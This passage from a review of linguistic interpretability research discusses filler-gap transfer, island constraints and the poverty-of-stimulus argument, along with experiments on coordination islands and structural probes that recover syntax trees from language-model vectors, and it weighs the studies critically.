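Directions worked better within a construction than across constructions, but there was substantial transfer both ways. Matching the animacy of the fillers helped again. Directions trained on topicalization transferred better to questions than the reverse, by 0.57 on average. Desai and Nair had expected transfer to go mainly from common questions to rare topicalization, as the frequency account implies. They suggest that the representation for questions may be more specialised because the model sees so many of them. In the text of their appendix, they report that the two kinds of transfer become similar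 with further training, but in a figure caption there they describe the gap as persisting and slightly increasing. The direction of transfer is therefore an uncertain basis for any claim about how models learn rare constructions.

Desai and Nair also conclude that models need far more data than people do. Children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by about 18 months, but the model's scores were still weak after 10 million tokens, which correspond to the input of a child between 2 and 5. The comparison is rough because ODDS tends to rise as a model becomes more confident in its predictions, so a low score early in training may partly reflect general uncertainty. The threshold of 8 for a strong effect also comes from the Pythia models, and no equivalent exists for children. Desai and Nair did not include controls such as agreement or arbitrary next words, or test the directions on a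 separate vocabulary. The experiment shows that some transfer between the two constructions can arise in a small model with limited data, but it is as uncertain here as in the larger models whether that transfer comes from a general filler representation.

### A filler-gap mechanism or a more general one

Intervention experiments on transformers all indicate that filler-gap constructions have more in common inside a model than their surface forms suggest. The evidence is mixed on whether what they share is specific to fillers and gaps. Filler-gap directions transfer poorly to agreement, which suggests that it is, but amplifying three heads improves performance on agreement and NPIs, which suggests a more general mechanism.

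Both results have weaknesses. The direction may have overfitted to particular words, in which case it would transfer poorly to agreement whether or not the model has a separate mechanism for fillers. Kumon and Yanaka do not report amplifying three other heads for comparison, and amplifying any influential heads in the middle layers might help on some of the tests. Some of the gains on agreement could also come from filler-gap processing itself. A relative clause contains a gap, so a model that detects the gap better will detect sooner that the clause is over and the main verb is due. This would not explain the gains on sentences where the attractor is in a prepositional phrase, which has no gap.

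The two results are compatible if the same heads contribute to many syntactic phenomena but carry separate information for each. For example, head 7.5 might represent "a filler still needs a gap" along one direction and "the subject is plural" along another. Swapping activity along the first direction would change whether the model predicts a gap without affecting the verb's number, as in the DAS experiments. Multiplying the head's whole output by 1.5 would strengthen both signals, as in the BLiMP experiment.

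The most plausible reading of the present evidence is that the three heads serve several kinds of long-distance dependency, and that the representation of the filler is at least partly shared across constructions but tied to particular words. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general. The data don't establish this, because a head could help with agreement across an attractor by retrieving the right noun without representing the structure that makes it the right one. The agreement circuit described earlier for the same model, Pythia 1B, depends on a single attention head that carries the subject's number along one direction. Patching heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 with sentences that differ only in the number of the subject would show whether agreement uses the same route.

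## Islands: when a filler-gap dependency is blocked

A filler such as "what" makes a gap likely later in the sentence, except inside an island. The directions and attention heads described in the last section carry information about the filler forward, but something must also block the dependency where English does not allow it. If a model has a mechanism that does this, researchers should be able to disable it and make the model predict a gap where speakers reject one.

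### Ross's ban and its exceptions

The linguist John Robert Ross coined the term "island" in 1967, and coordinations were among his examples. His Coordinate Structure Constraint forbids displacing a phrase from only one half of a coordination. "I know what she hates art and loves" violates it, because "what" is the object of "loves" but not of "hates". The constraint allows displacing a phrase from both halves at once, as in "I know what she painted and sold", which linguists call across-the-board movement.

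Yet speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw", where "what" also belongs only to the second half. To explain such cases, Ross proposed that "went to the store and bought" derives from "went to the store to buy", so its "and" only looks like a coordination. Later linguists rejected that derivation but kept the idea that the two halves relate differently in the acceptable cases. Andrew Kehler argued in 2002 that displacement from only one half is possible when the two events form a natural sequence or when one causes the other, but not when they are merely parallel.

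Fergus, Belluck and colleagues measured the exceptions in 2025 by asking 442 people to rate questions such as "What did she bake cookies and win?" from 1 to 7, with about 20 people judging each of 46 verb phrases. The ratings varied by degrees rather than falling into two groups. The researchers suggest that a question sounds better the more its two verbs describe a single complex state. They also noticed that the first verb in many of the better phrases is intransitive (it has no object).

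### Why islands support the case for innate grammar

Children hear few filler-gap sentences, and nearly all of those are acceptable. Nothing they hear marks an island violation as unacceptable, and never having heard one is weak evidence that it is, because they have never heard most acceptable sentences either. Even so, children in the same language community end up with largely the same islands. The linguist Cedric Boeckx wrote in 2012 that the analyses of islands offer "perhaps the strongest case" for a mental module specific to language.

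This is an instance of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which goes back to Chomsky. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, a manuscript that the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* later published, set it out in steps:

1. Children acquire their language either by general-purpose learning or by learning with strong biases specific to language.
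2. What they hear fits infinitely many possible grammars.
3. They consistently arrive at the right one.
4. No general-purpose learning method favours the right grammar over the others.
5. Children therefore learn with a strong bias specific to language.

Neural networks are relevant to step 4 because they are general-purpose learners. An LSTM or a transformer starts from random weights, and engineers use the same designs to recognize handwriting and predict stock prices. If such a network learns islands from text, step 4 is false and the argument fails, whether or not children learn in the same way. A network's failure to learn islands is less informative, because another general-purpose learner might succeed.

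### How far networks learn islands from text

Wilcox and colleagues tested the LSTM from Gulordava's group, Google's larger LSTM, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Assuming that a child hears about 30,000 words a day, they estimated that the Gulordava LSTM's training text equals 8 years of listening, the Google LSTM's 80 years, GPT-2's 10 lifetimes and GPT-3's 100 lifetimes.

Inside an island, a filler such as "what" or "who" should not change how strongly a language model expects a gap or an ordinary object. Wilcox and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the strongest evidence of this would be an effect of exactly zero, but they counted a significant reduction as success. A later study used the same criterion when it compared sentences with "what" or "who" to sentences with "that" for seven types of island.

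A network might also expect gaps less inside islands because it loses track of all dependencies in a complicated sentence. To check this, Wilcox and colleagues tested a dependency that islands do not affect, the gender match between a noun and a later pronoun. Given "The actress got mad after they insulted", a network should expect "her performance" more than "his performance", even though the pronoun is inside an island. The networks kept this expectation inside islands, while their expectation of gaps dropped.

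The drop was significant in 24 of the 28 tests and largest for coordinations. Google's LSTM and GPT-3 passed on all seven island types, while GPT-2 and the Gulordava LSTM each failed on two. Wilcox and colleagues call the result "a strong refutation" of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus for islands. But only the Gulordava LSTM was trained on roughly a child's amount of text, so at that scale the refutation holds for at most five of the seven types. The study's coordination items joined nouns, as in "I know what the man bought the painting and at the antique shop", so they did not test the acceptable exceptions with verbs.

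### Gaps that rescue other gaps

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied that speakers also know when a second gap makes an island violation acceptable. "I know who Mary talked to yesterday and will insult you tomorrow" is bad, but removing "you" makes it good, because both halves then have a gap. A second gap also helps when the first is inside a subject. "I know who Mary's talking to insulted John yesterday" is bad, but it improves without "John". Linguists call the gap after "to" in this sentence a parasitic gap, because it depends on the gap after "insulted".

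On one hand-picked example each of across-the-board movement and parasitic gaps, all four networks gave the ungrammatical continuation a higher probability than the grammatical one. Because a network might favour a name over "tomorrow" because of word frequency, Lan and colleagues then used a more lenient test, which a network passes if a filler raises its preference for a gap compared with the same sentence without a filler. On thousands of template sentences, the networks passed between 90% and 99% of the time for across-the-board movement. For parasitic gaps, GPT-3 passed about 98% of the time and the others between 69% and 88%.

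Lan and colleagues count even the best of these scores as failure, because the errors include simple sentences about which speakers have no doubt. That standard is severe for a score of 99% but fair for one of 69%. To test whether the errors came from the networks or from their training text, they retrained the Gulordava LSTM with several thousand added sentences of each kind. Accuracy on new word combinations rose from 77% to 100% for parasitic gaps and from 88% to 98% for across-the-board movement. They tentatively infer that the original text contained too little evidence of these constructions, which would support the argument for innate biases.

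The retraining shows that the network can learn these patterns from direct examples, but not that ordinary text lacks the information, because the added sentences came from the same templates as the test sentences. After training on thousands of sentences like "I know who John's praising of annoyed today", the network could have learned how that template continues without learning anything general about gaps.

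In the version they published in 2024, Lan and colleagues cover seven models and limit their main claim to training texts about as large as the input children receive. The smallest text, a collection of speech to children, amounts to only 10 months of listening, so a model's failure after training on it would be weak evidence about what it could learn from several years of speech. They treat the networks only as stand-ins for a better general-purpose learner. Katzir separately disputed Steven Piantadosi's bolder proposal that language models are themselves serious theories of human linguistic cognition.

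The networks have weakened the argument for English islands without refuting it. They learn from text alone that a gap is less likely inside many islands, which a defender of step 4 would not have expected. But no network in these studies has reliably learned the whole pattern, including the rescues, from a child's amount of text.

Wilcox and colleagues conclude that the strongest arguments about innateness will now come from comparing languages. Norwegian is useful because it permits displacement from some structures that are islands in English, so a learner has to discover which bans apply. Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues titled their 2023 study *Neural networks can learn patterns of island-insensitivity in Norwegian*. If they are right, a network can learn from text that a structure is not an island, as well as that it is one. Coordination islands are harder to explain by exposure, since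 the ban on displacing a phrase from only one half of a coordination reportedly holds across many languages.

### Twenty-five models and the human ratings

All of these tests measure predictions, whereas Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, looked inside the models for what blocks the dependency in a coordination. They took the phrases and ratings that Fergus and colleagues had collected, turned the questions into statements such as "I know what she baked cookies and won", and kept 33 phrases that suited the method. The rated sentences therefore differ slightly from the ones the models were given, though the difference probably matters little.

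Their first experiment used the wh-licensing score, which measures how strongly the filler shifts a model's prediction from an object to a gap. They averaged it over 400 sentence pairs for each phrase, in 25 models from 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The correlation between these averages and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, so the ratings account for 29% to 64% of the variation in a model's average scores.

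For the later experiments, Boguraev and Mahowald chose three small models that had matched people well: GPT-2, Pythia with 410 million parameters, and Qwen2 with 0.5 billion. They picked 16 phrases that people and models both placed near one end of the scale.

| Phrase after "what she" | Human rating | GPT-2 | Pythia | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
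| went home and got | 6.26 | 4.70 | 5.58 | 5.04 |
| came back and talked about | 6.17 | 5.17 | 5.29 | 5.89 |
| woke up and smelled | 6.16 | 5.76 | 5.85 | 7.13 |
| ran out and got | 5.89 | 2.99 | 5.48 | 4.69 |
| woke up and thought of | 5.79 | 6.35 | 6.86 | 7.06 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| sat back and enjoyed | 5.00 | 5.99 | 4.28 | 3.80 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
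| called his boyfriend and painted | 2.28 | 0.25 | −0.65 | 0.01 |
| played soccer and planted | 2.22 | 0.95 | 1.80 | −0.57 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| ate candy and developed | 2.11 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 1.34 |
| read a magazine and enrolled in | 2.11 | 1.97 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| loved painting and enrolled in | 2.00 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| picked strawberries and wrote | 1.89 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

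In all three models, the scores completely separate the eight accepted phrases from the eight rejected ones. Within each group, they agree less well with people's ratings. The correlation among the accepted phrases is about 0.67 for Pythia, 0.49 for Qwen2 and 0.09 for GPT-2, and among the rejected ones it is close to zero or negative. Eight phrases with similar ratings are too few to prove that the models miss finer distinctions, but much of the evidence for a smooth gradient has to come from the 17 phrases between the two groups.

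### Ordinary questions and coordinations

The second experiment tested whether models process coordinations with the same mechanisms as other questions. Boguraev and Mahowald trained DAS directions on ordinary pairs such as "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got", then swapped activity along those directions in the coordinations. They did this in every layer, at the residual stream, the output of the attention heads, and the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. They subtracted from each ODDS score the score of a control direction trained on the same pairs with flipped labels.

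The directions worked well on new ordinary questions. In the coordinations, their effect correlated strongly with the wh-licensing score, so the swap had the largest effect where the model already predicted a gap. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the model processes the acceptable coordinations through the usual filler-gap mechanism, and that the others block this mechanism to varying degrees.

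Part of that correlation follows from how the two scores are defined. The wh-licensing score is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of a gap change when "what" replaces "that" in the text. ODDS is the same measure for a swap inside the network. If that swap reproduced the whole effect of changing the word, the two scores would be equal, apart from the base of the logarithm. Any direction that captures the presence of a filler should therefore have a larger effect in sentences where the filler matters more, whatever the reason for the difference.

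Directions from ordinary questions carry over to the acceptable coordinations, which they would not do if the model had learned those phrases as separate idioms. This finding is more informative than the weak effect in the unacceptable coordinations, which shows that the filler has little influence there but not that a particular component blocks it.

### Lifting the block

Boguraev and Mahowald therefore looked for the block directly. They paired unacceptable sentences, such as "I saw what she baked cookies and won", with acceptable ones, such as "I saw what she looked down and saw". They then trained a direction to make the model continue the unacceptable sentence as if it were the acceptable one. In each of five training runs, they trained on six randomly chosen phrases from each group of eight and tested on the other two.

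The swaps also worked on the phrases left out of training, which is a better check on vocabulary than many DAS studies have made, though the sentence frame stayed the same. The study shows that researchers can lift the block, but it did not test whether they can impose it. "I saw what she baked cookies and won" has no grammatical next word, so there was no correct answer to push the model towards from an acceptable sentence.

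To test for gradience, Boguraev and Mahowald measured where all 33 phrases fell along each direction. The positions correlated strongly with the models' wh-licensing scores. However, the training material came from 16 of these phrases, which lie at the two extremes. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if the phrases between them are in the wrong order. A correlation over the other 17 phrases would be a fairer test, but Boguraev and Mahowald don't report one.

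They report that the positions match the human ratings better than they match the models' own scores. This is odd, because a direction that is meant to control the model's behaviour should match that behaviour best. The direction may encode a property of the phrases that also influences people, and the model may use this property along with others to predict the next word.

The timing suggests that the block originates in the first verb phrase. Some effect was present from the first verb onwards, although Boguraev and Mahowald had expected it mainly at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether there is a gap for "what" to fill. In GPT-2 the effect was strong from the words after the first verb through the last verb, while in Pythia and Qwen2 it stayed weak until the last position.

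### Two kinds of "and"

In their last experiment, Boguraev and Mahowald investigated what the blocking direction encodes. They cut English books from Project Gutenberg into pieces of eight tokens, ran GPT-2 on 100,000 of them, and measured each piece along the direction they had found at "and" in layer 6. They then read the 75 pieces with the highest values and the 75 with the lowest.

At the acceptable end, "and" often links two actions, as in "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see". Words such as "to" and "for" also appear there, expressing purpose or consequence. At the unacceptable end, "and" mostly joins things, as in "meat and bread" or "books and papers", and "or", "nor" and commas also appear. Boguraev and Mahowald propose that GPT-2 represents two kinds of "and", one that relates events and one that only conjoins. Unlike Ross and Kehler, whose accounts are similar, they treat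 the difference as a matter of degree in the word's meaning.

Other entries in the same list fit this proposal badly. The phrases "walking back and forth", "pacing back and forth" and "to and fro" are near the top of the acceptable end, but their "and" joins two adverbs and relates no events. Like the accepted phrases in the training set, they have a word like "back", "up" or "down" just before "and".

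GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so its vector at "and" is computed without the second verb. Kehler's distinction depends on how the two events relate, and at that point the text has described only the first. The vector may encode a prediction about what kind of event will follow, but it could equally well encode what kind of phrase came before, in which case the difference comes from the first verb phrase, not from "and".

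### Transitivity as a rival explanation

Boguraev and Mahowald tested how well the first verb phrase predicts whether extraction is acceptable. They trained a simple classifier on GloVe vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. The classifier had no access to the second verb, to "and" or to any sentence structure. Tested on each of the 16 phrases after training on the other 15, it was correct for 12 (75%) using the first verb alone and for all 16 using the whole first verb phrase. Two of the 16 phrases begin with "woke up", so when one was held out, the training data still contained an identical first verb phrase. This repetition alone cannot explain 12 or 16 correct predictions.

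The task is so easy because all eight rejected phrases in the table have an object after the first verb (cookies, candy, soccer, dinner and so on), while none of the eight accepted ones does. A direction that encoded only whether the first verb has an object would separate the training phrases perfectly, and it would put "meat and bread" at one end of the Gutenberg list and "sat down to make" at the other. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they cannot rule out transitivity, which no method could do with these 16 phrases.

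Their results do count against the hypothesis that the models apply Ross's ban without exception. If they did, "what" would have as little effect after "looked down and saw" as after "baked cookies and won", but in all three models its effect is several times larger in the first case. The strength of the dependency therefore depends on the words in the coordination, as it does for people.

It is still unclear whether the underlying distinction is graded. A middling average from 20 people can mean that everyone finds a sentence half acceptable, or that half of them accept it and half reject it. Similarly, a model could distinguish two kinds of "and" but assign intermediate probabilities because it is uncertain which kind a sentence contains. Ross's categorical analysis, combined with uncertainty, therefore predicts much the same scores as a graded property of "and". The experiments support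 a lexical influence on the block, but they do not show whether the constraint is categorical or the meaning of "and" is graded.

A sharper test would use phrases whose acceptability doesn't follow from transitivity. Fergus and colleagues report that many of the better phrases have an intransitive first verb, so there should be exceptions. If the direction placed phrases that speakers accept, but whose first verb has an object, alongside "looked down and saw", it would be tracking something closer to what speakers know, whereas placing them alongside "baked cookies and won" would suggest it tracks whether the first verb has an object.

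The proposal about people also needs evidence from human experiments. Boguraev and Mahowald suggest two, but have not run them. One would test whether a phrase like "went out and got" primes readers for "riding up to him" more than for "drank whiskey and ate". The other would test whether readers' eye movements show that the first verb already affects their expectation of a gap. Boguraev and Mahowald also caution that their models were trained on far more text than a child hears, which limits what the results imply about innateness, and that larger models may behave differently and use other mechanisms.

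## Syntax trees read out of word vectors

Agreement, filler-gap dependencies and islands each involve only a few words, but linguists explain all three with a structure that covers the whole sentence. If a network stored that structure in its word vectors, it could use the same representation for all three. Most researchers searching for such a structure look for dependency trees, because they can compare their results with treebanks, large collections of sentences annotated with their trees. Their most influential tool is the structural probe.

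### From distances to a tree

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between word vectors match distances in a sentence's syntax tree. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of edges on the path between them. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked", so each of these pairs has distance 1, while "the" and "barked" have distance 2. These distances determine the tree, because two words share an edge exactly when their distance is 1.

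A word's vector also holds information about meaning and much else, which affects its distance from other vectors. The probe therefore multiplies every vector by a matrix B before it measures distances. For the vectors h<sub>i</sub> and h<sub>j</sub> of two words, the squared distance is

d<sub>B</sub>(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>)² = (B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>))<sup>T</sup> (B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>))

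Training adjusts B, and leaves the network's own weights alone, to minimise

Σ<sub>s</sub> (1/|s|²) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> | d<sub>T</sub>(w<sub>i</sub>, w<sub>j</sub>) − d<sub>B</sub>(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>)² |

Here d<sub>T</sub> is the distance in the annotated tree and |s| is the length of sentence s. A 20-word sentence has 400 ordered word pairs and a 5-word sentence has 25, so dividing by the squared length stops long sentences from dominating.

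To turn the predicted distances into a tree, the researcher takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Suppose the probe predicts a distance of 1.2 between "the" and "dog", 0.9 between "dog" and "barked", and 1.5 between "the" and "barked". The minimum spanning tree consists of the first two edges, which is the correct tree even though the third distance should have been 2.

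This tree does not show which of two linked words depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second matrix to predict each word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root of the tree. The root, "barked", has depth 0, "dog" has 1 and "the" has 2. The predicted depth is the squared length of the transformed vector:

‖h<sub>i</sub>‖<sub>B</sub>² = (Bh<sub>i</sub>)<sup>T</sup> (Bh<sub>i</sub>)

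Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent.

### Why the distance is squared

If "the" is at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "barked" at (1, 1), the squared distance is 1 from "the" to "dog", 1 from "dog" to "barked", and 1² + 1² = 2 from "the" to "barked". These equal the distances in the tree. The ordinary distance from "the" to "barked" is √2, about 1.41, which is less than the tree distance of 2.

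Ordinary distances between word vectors can match the distances in a three-word sentence's syntax tree if the three points lie on a straight line, but this fails once a word has three dependents. In "Dogs often bark loudly", "dogs", "often" and "loudly" are each one edge from "bark" and two edges from one another. Two points that are 1 away from "bark" and 2 away from each other must be directly opposite each other, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. Squared distances fit if "bark" is at the origin and its dependents are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because each dependent is then at a squared distance of 1 from "bark" and 2 from the other dependents.

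Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, proved that any tree can be embedded so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of edges between them. Each edge becomes a step of length one, perpendicular to all the other steps, so a sentence of *n* words needs *n* − 1 dimensions. If two words are *m* edges apart, *m* perpendicular steps lead from one to the other, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance is *m*. They also proved that for any power lower than 2, some tree has no exact embedding. Hewitt and Manning had found by trial that squared distances worked better but had not explained why.

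The proof also applies to incorrect trees, which fit into the space as exactly as correct ones. The probe is a meaningful test only because a single matrix has to work for every sentence, including sentences outside its training set. The fit in real networks is approximate. In BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of an edge ranged from about 1.2 to about 2.5, depending on the type of dependency, whereas a perfect embedding would give 1 for every type.

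### Scores for BERT, ELMo and the baselines

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probe on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank. They compared BERT and ELMo, a model built from LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions, with four baselines:

- a chain that links each word to the next
- ELMo's word vectors before any context enters them
- an average of those vectors over the whole sentence, in which a word's weight halves with each step of distance
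- the same vectors after one LSTM layer with random weights

The main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of the true tree's edges that appear in the predicted tree. Because UUAS depends mostly on which words are closest, Hewitt and Manning also report a Spearman correlation. For each word, this compares the order of the other words by predicted distance with their order by distance in the true tree. They average the correlations over sentences of 5 to 50 words. For depth, they report the Spearman correlation between predicted and true depth, and how often the probe identifies the root.

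| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Weighted average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Random LSTM layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
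| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The chain recovers almost half of the edges without any knowledge of English, and an untrained LSTM layer raises the score to almost 60. Training therefore adds about 17 points for ELMo and 23 for BERT-large, which is still a substantial gain for a probe that can only rotate, stretch and flatten the space. Hewitt and Manning found no further gain in UUAS when B kept more than 64 or 128 dimensions, although the networks' vectors have 768 or 1,024.

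They concede that a neural network probe would almost certainly recover more edges. They chose the simpler probe because it tests a much stricter hypothesis, that the geometry of the space encodes the tree distance between every pair of words in a sentence.

### Invented words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, asked whether a probe could reach such scores by using word meanings. In "the chef cooked the meal", "cooked" and "meal" are related in meaning and also linked in the syntax tree, so a probe could link them without any information about structure.

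They took the test sentences of the English Web Treebank and replaced as many nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as they could with invented words of the same category and form, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The invented words look like English and have English endings, and the small grammatical words stay in place, so the syntax trees do not change. A probe that extracts only syntax should do equally well on both versions.

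Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. The perceptron probe learns the same kind of distance function as the structural probe, but it is trained only to get the minimum spanning tree right, not the longer distances. On the invented words, the perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three networks.

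They scored the structural probe by its distance correlation and compared it with an even simpler baseline, which always predicts the tree made of the most frequent edges for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 scored by linking each word to the next.

Much of what the probes recover in ordinary text therefore depends on familiar words, but not all of it. On the invented words, BERT with the perceptron probe still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that uses only each word and its position. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about the networks themselves, because a probe trained on ordinary text may have learned to rely on meaning even if the vectors also contain purely syntactic information. Testing this would have required training the probes on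 invented words too, and they did not have enough of them.

They also point out that an undirected tree without labels specifies little. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, some far more common than others, but more than a billion when the trees include directions and the 36 dependency types of their treebank.

### Adding the type and direction of a dependency

In "the dog chased the cat", both "dog" and "cat" are one edge from "chased", so the structural probe does not distinguish subject from object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced the polar probe, which also uses the direction of the vector from one word to the other. The probe is trained so that each type of dependency has its own direction. Swapping the two words reverses the vector, so its direction can also show which word is the head.

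In Llama-2-7B, the polar probe had about the same UUAS as the structural probe, with the best results at layer 16 of 32. It outperformed the structural probe by around 80% at identifying the type of dependency, but the size of this lead means little because the structural probe's objective doesn't train it to separate the types. A polar probe trained on a network with random weights did no better than chance on the objective that separates the types. This result is more informative, because it shows that the information about types comes from the network's training.

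### Neighbouring words and familiar heads

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, the group behind the polar probe, tested which properties of a dependency make it hard for either probe to recover. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and checked for each edge in the annotated trees whether the predicted tree contained it. They compared three properties:

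- Linear distance, the number of positions between the two words in the sentence, had the strongest effect. Both probes recovered far fewer edges between distant words.
- Depth in the tree also reduced accuracy. At a depth of 10, the probes did about as well as distances between the networks' raw vectors, with no trained matrix.
- Surprisal made little difference, so the probes recovered edges between unexpected words about as well as between predictable ones.

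Because these properties are related in ordinary text, the researchers also generated 80,000 sentences that vary them separately. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", placing three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In nested clauses, distance affected accuracy more than depth did. The innermost subject and verb are the deepest pair but also the closest together, and the probes recovered that pair better than the outer ones.

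The polar probe produced more wrong trees than right ones when a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse". It made more errors when the second noun had the same number as the subject, and when the verb had the wrong form. It did somewhat better on BERT-large, which processes context on both sides of each word.

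This fits poorly with one of the original arguments for trees. Hewitt and Manning suggested that a network with a tree in its vectors could choose the right verb despite attractors, because the verb is closer to its subject in the tree than to any other noun. Language models usually do choose the right verb after one prepositional phrase, but the trees the polar probe recovers from such sentences often attach the verb to the wrong noun. Either the networks get the verb's number from something other than these trees, or the probe distorts the trees they have. Diego-Simón and colleagues give reasons to suspect the probe. Most dependencies in its training data link adjacent words, and because the probe is linear, it would distort a tree that the network stores in a curved form.

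Diego-Simón and colleagues conclude that structural properties affect the probes more than statistical ones do, and they expect probes to handle nonsensical sentences better than long or deep dependencies. Their evidence on surprisal is not enough to support that expectation. A word that is unexpected in its context still has a meaning and a familiar category, whereas an invented word has neither in the network's vocabulary, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found large losses in performance on invented words. The strongest influence that Diego-Simón and colleagues identified, the distance between words in the sentence, is also a surface property that a theory of syntax is meant to disregard.

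In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) calculated the score separately for each type of dependency in the Penn Treebank. They used BERT-base, GPT-2, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and two newer relatives of BERT. The probe did best on dependencies within fixed expressions and between a passive auxiliary and its verb. It did worst on dependencies that link two clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", where "forgot" depends on "burned". Frequency does not explain the difference, since these clause links are about as common in the treebank as passive auxiliaries.

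Two properties predicted most of the variation between dependency types. One was again linear distance, with accuracy falling steeply over the first few words and then leveling off. The other was how varied a dependency's head words were, measured by the similarity of their word vectors. The more varied the heads, the fewer of the edges the probe recovered. If the network represented "subject of" as a relation independent of particular words, the variety of the heads should make no difference. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore describe the representation as limited in its abstraction. They conjecture, but have not tested, that attention heads find it harder to link a dependent to its head when the possible heads point in many directions. None of the results appeared when they repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with scrambled word order, so information about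 which words occur together is not enough to produce them.

### Whose tree is it?

All these scores measure agreement with trees that human annotators drew according to a scheme, and schemes differ. In the analysis above, "dog" is the head of "the dog", so "the" is two edges from "barked". Many syntacticians instead treat "the" as the head. Then "the" depends on "barked" and "dog" depends on "the", so "the" is one edge from "barked" and "dog" is two. Hewitt and Manning argue that a probe trained on distances avoids such somewhat arbitrary decisions, because the representation can differ from the annotation in places and still encode roughly the same overall structure. That is reasonable for long sentences, where the choice of head changes most distances only slightly, but in "the dog barked" the choice changes two of the three distances the probe has to match.

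In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) measured how much the scheme matters by training structural probes on the same sentences under two schemes. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly, so in a phrase such as "chased the cat from the room", "room" depends on "chased" and "from" depends on "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives grammatical words a larger role, so "from" depends on "chased" and "room" depends on "from". They combined the distance and depth probes to get directed trees, and tested multilingual BERT and ELMo on 13 languages.

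UD trees fitted BERT better on average, by 3 points at layer 7 and by 4 points in a weighted average of all layers. The advantage was over 10 points for Italian and Japanese, but SUD trees fitted better in some layers for Basque and Turkish. UD's overall advantage is not because SUD trees are harder to learn, since a full parser built on BERT linked 89.9% of words to the correct head when trained on UD and 89.6% when trained on SUD.

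Tree height accounts for much of the preference for UD over SUD. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.91 in height against 4.20 for UD trees, because grammatical words add steps between content words. Across the 13 languages, the extra height of SUD trees correlated with the advantage of UD at 0.82. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes lose accuracy on deep dependencies, which suggests that the structural probe does better on flat trees whatever the network represents. Kulmizev and colleagues' result therefore does not show that BERT analyses sentences the way UD does.

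### Minimalist phases

The Minimalist Program, which Chomsky developed from the 1990s, departs further from dependency grammar. In this framework, the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases, which dependency trees do not represent. Once a phase is complete, later operations can reach only its edge, so a word like "what" has to stop at the edge of each phase as it moves to the front of the sentence. English has two kinds of phase, the full clause and a layer of the verb phrase that introduces the subject.

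Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used standard structural probes to look for evidence of phases. They trained the probes on Universal Dependencies (UD) trees, then measured the probe distances between two pairs of words in questions where, on their analysis, the number of phases changes but the UD distances stay the same. Any difference in the probe distances should reflect something that the UD distances leave out.

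| | "What did she see him eat?" | "What did she expect him to eat?" | "What did she think he ate?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase boundaries that "what" crosses | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| UD distance, "what" to "him"/"he" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| UD distance, "him"/"he" to "eat"/"ate" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
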